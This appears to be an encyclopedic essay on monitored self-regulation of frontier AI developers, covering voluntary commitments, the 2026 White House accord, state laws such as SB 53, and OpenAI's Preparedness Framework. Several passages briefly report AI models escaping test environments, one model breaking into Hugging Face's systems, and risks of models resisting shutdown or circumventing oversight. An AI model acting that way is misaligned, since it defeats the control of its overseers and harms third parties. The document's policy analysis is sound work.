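# Monitored self-regulation of AI developers and what public oversight adds to voluntary commitments

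## What monitored self-regulation is

Under monitored self-regulation, companies set and apply their own safety rules, while a public authority checks whether they comply and can respond to breaches. In artificial intelligence, these companies are mostly frontier developers, the few firms that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A frontier developer typically has a safety framework, a document that states which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of danger. Monitored self-regulation is a middle course between leaving these frameworks alone and replacing them with detailed government rules.

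The definition requires that an official have both the power to inspect and the power to act on what he finds. Without the power to act, he can only observe breaches, and if he can't inspect, he will punish only the breaches that the press reports.

"Monitored self-regulation" has no fixed meaning. Scholars of regulation use several related terms, and even "self-regulation" is broad. Hemphill and Longstreet, in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, use a definition that covers both standards a firm adopts where no law exists and standards that help it meet or exceed an existing law. In the first case the firm answers to its customers and its conscience, while in the second a statute backs its promises. People who disagree about whether self-regulation works sometimes have different cases in mind.

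### From pledge to licence

Hemphill and Longstreet place forms of regulation on a spectrum from private autonomy, where market forces alone govern an industry, to direct government ownership. For AI, it is enough to consider the range from pledges to licences.

A pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. The White House accord, the agreement on safety controls and audits that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a pledge. The next step is voluntary testing, in which a company agrees to let a government body test its models but may decline next time. A stricter arrangement is a law that requires companies to write, publish and follow safety rules but leaves most of the content to them. A still stricter law sets the goals and lets companies show through a code of practice that they meet them. Under direct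 regulation, officials also write the technical requirements, such as the tests, the required scores and the physical security measures. Under licensing, a company also needs an authority's permission before it releases a model, or perhaps even before it trains one, much as a drug maker needs approval before it sells a new medicine.

Under monitored self-regulation, the law requires a company to keep safety rules but lets it do much of the writing. The main difference from licensing is that the company can release its model without waiting for approval, and any objection from the authority comes afterwards. This is tolerable for a product that the company can recall, but less so for an AI model whose files anyone can copy once they are public. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists this kind of rapid spread among the three features that make frontier models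 a distinct regulatory problem. The paper considers both a supervisor with power to punish non-compliance and a licensing system. It calls self-regulation an important first step, but one unlikely to give enough protection by itself.

Governments sometimes take care to keep oversight voluntary. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The same section rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

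### Older names for similar arrangements

The idea is much older than the AI industry. In 1982 the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed *enforced self-regulation*. The state would compel each company to write rules to suit its own business, and an agency would approve them or send them back. The company's own compliance staff would do most of the policing, but breaking the company's rules would be against the law. Ian Ayres and Braithwaite made this one element of *responsive regulation* in their 1992 book of that name. A responsive regulator begins with persuasion and turns to harsher measures when a company does not cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this escalation as an enforcement pyramid.

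Under *audited self-regulation*, a term from American administrative law, a legislature or agency has a private body apply the rules but keeps the power to review its decisions and step in, as the US government does with stock exchanges. *Management-based regulation*, which Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described in 2003, requires companies to plan. A food plant, for example, has to work out where contamination could enter, write down its precautions and keep records, but officials do not dictate the precautions. In 2010, Coglianese and Evan Mendelson used *meta-regulation*, the broadest of these terms, for any deliberate effort by an outside regulator to get companies to regulate themselves, whether by threat, reward or required planning.

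California describes the approach behind SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. The approach is also meant to produce evidence about AI risks on which legislators can base later laws.

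California's SB 53 is looser than Braithwaite's proposal. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can enforce what they wrote, but no agency has to approve the framework first. Under Braithwaite's proposal, a regulator could send a weak rule back to the company that wrote it.

Hemphill and Longstreet cite two 1983 papers that already described self-regulation as most promising when industry made the rules and government oversaw them. Hemphill and Longstreet themselves prefer to let industries define their own best practices, partly because they considered the danger low. They saw no existing AI that could pose an existential threat, and thought human-level intelligence at vastly greater speed was decades away, if it ever came. A reader who thinks the danger is nearer can accept their account of how self-regulation works and still want much more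 government oversight.

### Why companies write the rules, and the objection

Companies know more than officials do about their own models because they built them, hold the test results, and employ many of the people who can interpret those results. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers cite this as a reason for California's approach, writing that companies "hold much of the relevant technical expertise". The pool of such experts is small, as the contributors' notes to their report illustrate. Since doing the work, one writer has moved to Anthropic and another to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. One adviser has moved to OpenAI.

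One problem with this argument is that officials who know too little to write the rule may also know too little to check it. Some checks are easy, though. Finding out whether a company ran the promised test before the release takes access and persistence but no great skill in machine learning. Judging whether the test was any good takes nearly as much expertise as the company has. The hope in California is that disclosure will teach officials what they need to know, but this assumes they will have enough time to learn it.

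The other reason for the arrangement is that the technology changes faster than legislators can write laws. Ziosi and colleagues write that a law passed too early may entrench ineffective policies, while one passed too late leaves the public exposed in the meantime. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, so a list of required tests may omit the one that matters. They also struggled to define which models a law should cover, and conceded that their own definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested computing power as a starting point, but warned that a law's scope should not depend on it alone, because better data and algorithms can also produce leading performance. A legislature has to pass another law to change a number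 in a statute, whereas a company can revise its own document in a week.

The same ease lets a company soften a rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Governments can also move quickly. The June order gave officials 60 days to design the testing scheme, and they finished it in August. But the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to give key documents about it to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them and reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An executive branch can evidently match the industry's pace if it skips the stage at which the public reads the rule. Some of the usual delay serves a purpose, though. Wong observes in *Regulatory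 gaps and democratic oversight* that public policy takes a long time partly because democratic procedure requires lawmakers to hear many points of view.

An old objection to all this is that companies that write and apply their own rules are judges in their own case. A developer that finds its model too dangerous to release loses sales by withholding it, and a rival may ship something similar a month later. Much of the harm from a wrong release falls on other people. Even engineers acting in good faith can read a borderline result generously when a launch date depends on it. Wong's example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. The board can decide quickly and with wide discretion, but Meta funds it. In Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the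 University of Southern California, similarly doubted the wisdom of the White House accord's "so much faith in self-policing" when recent models had already caused hacking incidents.

Self-regulation can work despite this objection. Wong grants that lawyers and doctors regulate themselves in many countries and keep high standards. Monitoring answers the objection only in part. A company that expects an authority to read its results has a reason to record them honestly. But if the authority checks only compliance, it can't make the company commit to stricter standards, and a company that promises little will pass every inspection as long as it keeps its promises.

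Wong also worries that, in the longer run, rules companies drafted for their own purposes may become law without public debate about what they should contain. According to the Associated Press, the accord's signatories accepted that eventually it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

### A rule, information, a check and a consequence

Any such regime needs a rule, information about what the company did, a check on that information, and a consequence for a breach. Anderljung and colleagues name three building blocks: standards, visibility for regulators, and mechanisms to ensure compliance. The last covers both catching a breach and punishing it, which are better treated separately because a government can easily have one without the other.

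To see what each part does, suppose a developer promises that before releasing a new model, it will test the model on 200 tasks that involve breaking into computer networks. If the model completes more than 40, the developer will hold it back until added safeguards bring the number down to 40 or fewer.

Without the rule, the company has only made a statement like "we test our models responsibly". If the model completes 130 tasks and the company releases it, nobody can show that the company broke a promise. Even inspectors with full access and the power to fine couldn't do so, because they would have no standard to judge the result by.

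If the rule is back in place but outsiders have no information, the company could release the model even though it completes 55 tasks, and nobody outside the company would know. The company could keep breaking the rule for years unless an employee speaks up. That is one reason SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report incidents. Center Forward (2026) lists both among the law's main provisions.

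Without a check, the problem is harder to see. The company has to report how many tasks its model completed, and it truthfully reports 38. But the engineers gave the model ten minutes for each task and withheld software tools that any customer could have supplied. With an hour per task and the tools, the model would have completed 90. The report contains no lie, but it greatly understates what the model can do. Only someone who reruns the test, or at least reads closely how the engineers ran it, will find this out.

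Finally, suppose that an inspector does rerun the test and gets 90, but the authority imposes no penalty and only writes a letter. The company replies that it takes safety seriously and releases the model anyway. It may still lose some customers through bad publicity, but how many depends on what other news is competing for attention.

Strength in one part does not make up for the lack of another. Suppose a breach is worth $50 million to the company and the fine is $1 billion. If the authority discovers one breach in a hundred, the expected fine is $10 million, so the breach is still profitable. If it discovers one in five, a fine of $300 million makes the breach unprofitable, because the expected fine is $60 million. The smaller fine deters the company where the larger one does not, because better information and checking let the authority discover more breaches.

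### The regimes of December 2026

The White House accord contains the beginnings of a rule and a check. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes the American approach as self-regulatory. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls and work with an independent external auditor. A committee of each company's board will evaluate the auditors' reports, so the company's own directors receive the information first. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported on the day that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to be "policing each other".

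In early December, a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, met the six companies and agreed dates with them, including 31 December 2026 for hiring an auditor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord does not meet the definition of monitored self-regulation because the task force can set dates but cannot penalise a company for missing them.

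Testing agreements provide information and a check, but they set no score that a model must meet and no penalty if it does badly. The June order gives the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Separately, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first such agreements, which CAISI's predecessor signed with Anthropic and OpenAI. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that those three companies followed.

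The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November the Associated Press revealed that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). This matters for the check because the White House also negotiated the accord with the companies the centre tests. The UK AI Security Institute likewise tests models with their developers' consent.

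The state laws are the clearest American cases of monitored self-regulation. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and Ziosi et al. (Carnegie) credit it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks that companies must publish and implement. KPMG (2026) thinks the state laws could become a national standard in practice, but warns that the federal government may challenge or override some of them.

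The European Union has gone further towards direct regulation. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models. Developers can show that they comply by following the accompanying EU Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Those that decline to sign the code must still comply with the Act, under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office.

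| Regime | Date | Companies covered | Responsible authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (owner of xAI) | White House AI task force |
| US order on model testing (Executive Order 14409) | 2 June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General |
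| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; applies from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted mid-2026 | Developers of large frontier models | Illinois state authorities |
| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | Duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 | Developers that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU | AI Office |
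| UK testing agreements | Since November 2023 | Developers that consent, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute |

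## What voluntary commitments achieve without oversight

The White House accord is the third major set of safety promises that frontier developers have made to governments since 2023. Researchers have had time to check what companies did about the first two, made to the White House in 2023 and at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. That record is the baseline for judging public oversight, because inspections and fines are worth having only if they get companies to do more than promises alone do.

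### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined them in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models (attack them to find out what harm they can do), to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The other five promises dealt with rewards for outsiders who report flaws, marks that identify AI-made content, public reports on what models can do, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change. The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

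The promises had gaps from the start. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that they did not mention releasing a model's weights to the public, or how a company should decide whether to release a model. The July version also applied only to models more powerful than any already released. Read literally, it did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. The September version instead compared new models with the company's own best model.

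Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the text. They gathered what the 16 companies had published about themselves up to 31 December 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. A company earned a point if its own documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the promises. It is hard to say, for example, what a company has to do to "advance privacy".

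On average, the companies earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each had 67%, Nvidia had 50%, and several companies had 37%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed just five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored highest on the promise to mark AI-made sound and images, averaging 92%. But many earned these points automatically because they made no models that produce sound or images. The eight that did averaged 84%. Without the four indicators for this promise, the overall average falls to about 47%.

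Companies did worst on protecting their weights, with an average of 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower one.) Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and none got more than two of the three points. The counts for single indicators, also from Wang and colleagues, vary just as widely:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
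|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Set up or join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

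The promises at the top of the table are cheap to keep or help sales. A company that reports what its new model can do is also advertising it, and all 16 companies earned the point for a forum by joining a consortium run by the US government. Most of the promises at the bottom cost money or give somebody else some power over the company. For example, only OpenAI and Anthropic were credited with sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let officials test their models. The last row is an exception, since a public education campaign would be cheap and good publicity.

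### What the scores leave open

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof. A company can keep a promise without publishing proof, and only the promise on public reporting required it to publish. A company may be prudent to say little about its security, because a detailed description of its defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so others could probably disclose more than they do. Some zeros are also hard to interpret because the security promise covered only proprietary and unreleased weights, and in 2024 Meta let anyone download the weights of its main models.

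The scores can also overstate a company's performance. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other actions worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. Similarly, a company earns the same point for red-teaming its model whether the testing is lax or rigorous.

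The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because the study has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that did not sign. OpenAI had already hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised to do such testing. The companies that signed in July averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the promises better. If so, a high score partly reflects what the company would have done anyway.

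In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six answered. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and on reports by outsiders, which broadly matches the scores.

For all these reasons, 53% is not a compliance rate, and it is more useful as evidence about monitoring. Nearly a year and a half after the first companies signed, researchers who read hundreds of documents could not confirm, in almost half of the 480 cases, that the company had kept its word. The White House had set up no mechanism for checking whether companies did so.

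### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the next set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists most of the leading American developers, along with Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined later.

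These promises were more specific. Each company would set thresholds for the levels of risk it would not accept and explain how it would keep its models below them. It would publish both in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also committed companies to assign staff and money to the work and to be appropriately transparent to outsiders, including governments. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, emphasised that the companies had agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. Still, the companies chose the thresholds themselves and could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

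Anyone could check the promise because it had a deadline and a visible product. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, had signed later. The six original signatories missing from METR's count were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. xAI had published only a draft, which it said it would finish within three months. The final version came out in August.

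Three of the ten had published a framework before they promised one: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023, and Google DeepMind a few days before the summit. So at most seven of the original sixteen wrote a framework because of what they signed in Seoul. But Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in the first half of February 2025, which would have been unlikely without a deadline. The timing is probably the best evidence that a voluntary commitment can change what AI companies do.

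Checking whether a company follows its framework is harder than checking whether it has published one. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report on its safety tests, and published a short first report some weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right. The six companies that had missed the deadline for publishing a framework also faced no consequences beyond some bad publicity.

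### The White House accord, layer by layer

President Trump published the accord of September 2026 as a two-page document, and one page holds the signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The "super intelligence" in its title is the president's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments, and those five averaged 71% in the scoring study. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but are not among the six.

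The accord describes four layers of control. In the first, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The monitoring has to cover risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The company should also make sure its models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this last point to recent disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models had reached beyond their test environments.

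The accord doesn't define how much risk is too much. A developer has a control whether it holds back any model able to complete more than 40 of 200 hacking tasks or only those able to complete more than 140.

The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal. Banks have long done something similar, with one group of employees taking risks and another checking on them. Such a team can see far more than any outside visitor, but its members work for the people whose product they may have to delay.

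The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work. The accord does not specify who qualifies. Because the company designs the controls and the auditor assesses only whether they work, a company could receive a clean report for controls that work as designed but are much too weak.

Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company deals with the problems. Unlike an auditor, these directors have real power over the chief executive. But they answer mainly to the company and its shareholders, not to the people a dangerous model might harm. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect them.

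The original text had no dates. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026, and Stan lists them from the White House's statement:

| Deadline | What each company promised | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Internal controls |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Internal checking team |
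| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | External auditor |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors, who will check whether the company is keeping the accord | Board committee |

The order of these dates is a little odd, because the auditor starts up to a month before the company must have any standards to audit. The board committee may review compliance before the auditor has reported anything, and the White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes even this meeting as only an aim. A company that hires an auditor on 31 December has kept that commitment even if the audit is never finished.

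The accord also lacks an enforcer. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October it told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but it did not say what the consequences would be (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The administration does have informal means of pressure, such as federal contracts and the president's public displeasure, but it can apply or withhold them regardless of whether a company has kept its word.

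The accord provides no penalty either. A company that breaks it might conceivably face a penalty under older law, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers and has sued some for breaking their own privacy policies. But it is doubtful that a promise to the president about internal controls would count as a statement to consumers.

### The case for the accord and the case against it

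The accord's supporters see it as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Zuckerberg stressed the several layers of auditing and the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended (*Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Open Magazine). At the White House on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

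A better argument for the accord is its speed. If the companies keep to their dates, all six will have hired an auditor within about three months of signing. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from first proposal to law, and another year passed before its duties for general-purpose models applied. The accord could also give a later American law something to build on, such as auditors with some experience of frontier models and directors used to reading audit reports. Wang and colleagues are critical of voluntary commitments, but they grant that such commitments let companies try different ways of meeting a goal and can align practices across countries with different laws.

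Supporters can also point to other dangerous industries. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry consortia were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. But airlines and nuclear plants also need licences from public regulators, so their record supports using voluntary programmes alongside regulation and provides little evidence of how such programmes do alone.

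Critics doubt that the accord will make companies do anything they would rather not do. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that sign them, and open to public verification. The accord does better than its predecessor on the first two points. It names the bodies a company must set up and now includes dates for them, and it covers six companies instead of sixteen with very different businesses. Verification has hardly improved. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but the auditor reports to the board, and the company need not publish the findings. A researcher scoring the accord in 2028 might have less to go on than those who scored the 2023 promises,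 which at least included public reporting.

Critics also worry that voluntary commitments may take the place of law. In 2023, GovAI asked whether that year's commitments would help bring about regulation or block it. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI to replace those commitments.

How seriously to take this worry depends on what companies would do if they made voluntary commitments without oversight. The record in AI is too short and too poorly documented to settle that, but the chemical industry has a longer record.

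### Responsible Care, a promise with data

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies feared public anger and new laws. Canadian producers started a voluntary programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members pledged to follow codes of practice in areas such as pollution prevention, plant safety and emergency planning. Like the White House accord, the codes dealt mostly with how a company should manage its risks and set no maximum level of harm.

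Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They had an advantage over anyone who studies AI companies, because American law has required industrial plants since 1987 to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, whether or not their owner belongs to a programme. King and Lenox could therefore compare members with non-members over time.

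They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity, so that a kilogram of a very poisonous chemical counted for more than a kilogram of a mild one. Then they estimated what a plant of that size in that industry would normally release, and measured how far each plant was above or below this level. Suppose a normal paint factory releases 100 units and a member's factory of the same size releases 150. A few years later, the normal figure is 90 and the member's is 140. The member can truthfully report that it has cut its pollution, but it has gone from 50% above normal to about 56% above, so by this measure it has fallen behind.

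King and Lenox found that members polluted more than comparable companies to begin with. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and there was evidence that they improved more slowly. One might expect the opposite, since a dirtier plant usually has more cheap improvements left to make.

Their explanation was opportunism. A chemical company suffers when the public distrusts the industry, so every member gains from a programme that restores trust, and gains just as much if the others do the work. During the years studied, the association did not publish which members lagged behind, require outside audits or expel anyone for doing too little. A company with a poor record could therefore join, benefit from the programme's reputation and change very little.

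Slower improvement among members does not prove that membership slowed their progress, because the companies that joined differed from those that stayed out. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used a statistical method meant to separate the effect of membership from these differences. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this was a large difference.

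In a companion paper on industrial accidents, however, the same researchers found that membership of Responsible Care reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%. Both results may be right. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its workers and gets into the newspapers, while a steady release of solvent does none of these things. Companies therefore already want to avoid accidents, and a programme that teaches them how is useful to them. They have less reason to cut pollution, because doing so mostly benefits the neighbours.

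Something similar may happen under the accord. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer embarrasses its developer much as an explosion embarrasses a company, so developers have their own reasons to prevent it. They have less reason to spend money on a more thorough test for biological risks when nobody outside the company will read the results.

These studies describe Responsible Care before its members had to obtain certification from outside auditors, a requirement the association added in the years after 2001. The accord includes external auditors from the beginning, but a company that ignores their findings can still remain a member in good standing, as in the early programme.

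## The safety rules that companies write for themselves

An auditor needs a standard to check a company against. For frontier developers, that standard is mainly the safety framework, which each company writes for itself. Outsiders can check more when the company has written its framework precisely.

### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because the company had to apply the framework's strictest rule in 2026. OpenAI published this version in April 2025 and said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

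The framework deals only with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. To get on the main list, a danger has to meet five conditions. There must be a plausible route from the model to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to test for the ability involved. The harm must be severe, and people must not have been able to cause it with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must happen at once or be impossible to undo. OpenAI lists three areas that meet all five conditions, and sets two levels of capability for each:

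| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps a novice with basic technical training make a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes one from start to finish without human help |
| Cyberattacks | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws by itself | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
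| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Does AI research better than any human, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves and resist shutdown are on a second list, for further research.

The level determines what OpenAI has to do. A model that reaches High for weapons or cyberattacks needs tighter security during development and safeguards against misuse before release. For cyberattacks, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model itself before its own staff use it on a large scale. In 2025 the company had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and its rule was to "halt further development" of such a model until it had.

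OpenAI tests its models during development and before release to find out which level they have reached. But AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the framework gives no details of the tests. The company can therefore make a test easier or harder without changing the framework.

An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

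The rule for Critical models became a practical matter on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes the response. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, but some training and testing of Astra was going ahead under new security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold.

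OpenAI did slow down, and it estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what was being monitored. The framework probably had some influence on the slowdown, though the company also gave the Hugging Face breach as a reason. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule, because the framework's table doesn't make clear whether work on a model that *may* be Critical has to stop, or which work counts as "further development". OpenAI could also argue that it specified the necessary safeguards in August and was then free to continue. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working in late September on a framework for the safety documents it thinks developers should need before continuing such training.

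### What the law adds

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. Its required topics include the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks from internal deployment. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

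A company that breaks its framework now violates state law, and the Attorney General can seek a fine. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The statute also requires a company only to describe its approach to each topic and, like the White House accord, sets no minimum. According to the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, California has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be as it implements the law.

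The law may enforce a different framework from the one a company is best known for. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU the following May. OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond what the law requires.

Companies have some reason to keep their own safety rules separate from the law's requirements, because their definitions differ from the law's. SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that could help someone kill 500 people would meet the law's definition but not OpenAI's, which starts at thousands.

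The separation also makes some promises harder to enforce. OpenAI says the risk assessments in its compliance framework apply to models it has released, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. Its promise to halt development of a Critical model is in the other document. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and this might cover a company that advertised a rule and then ignored it, but that case would be harder to win than one over a plain breach of the framework.

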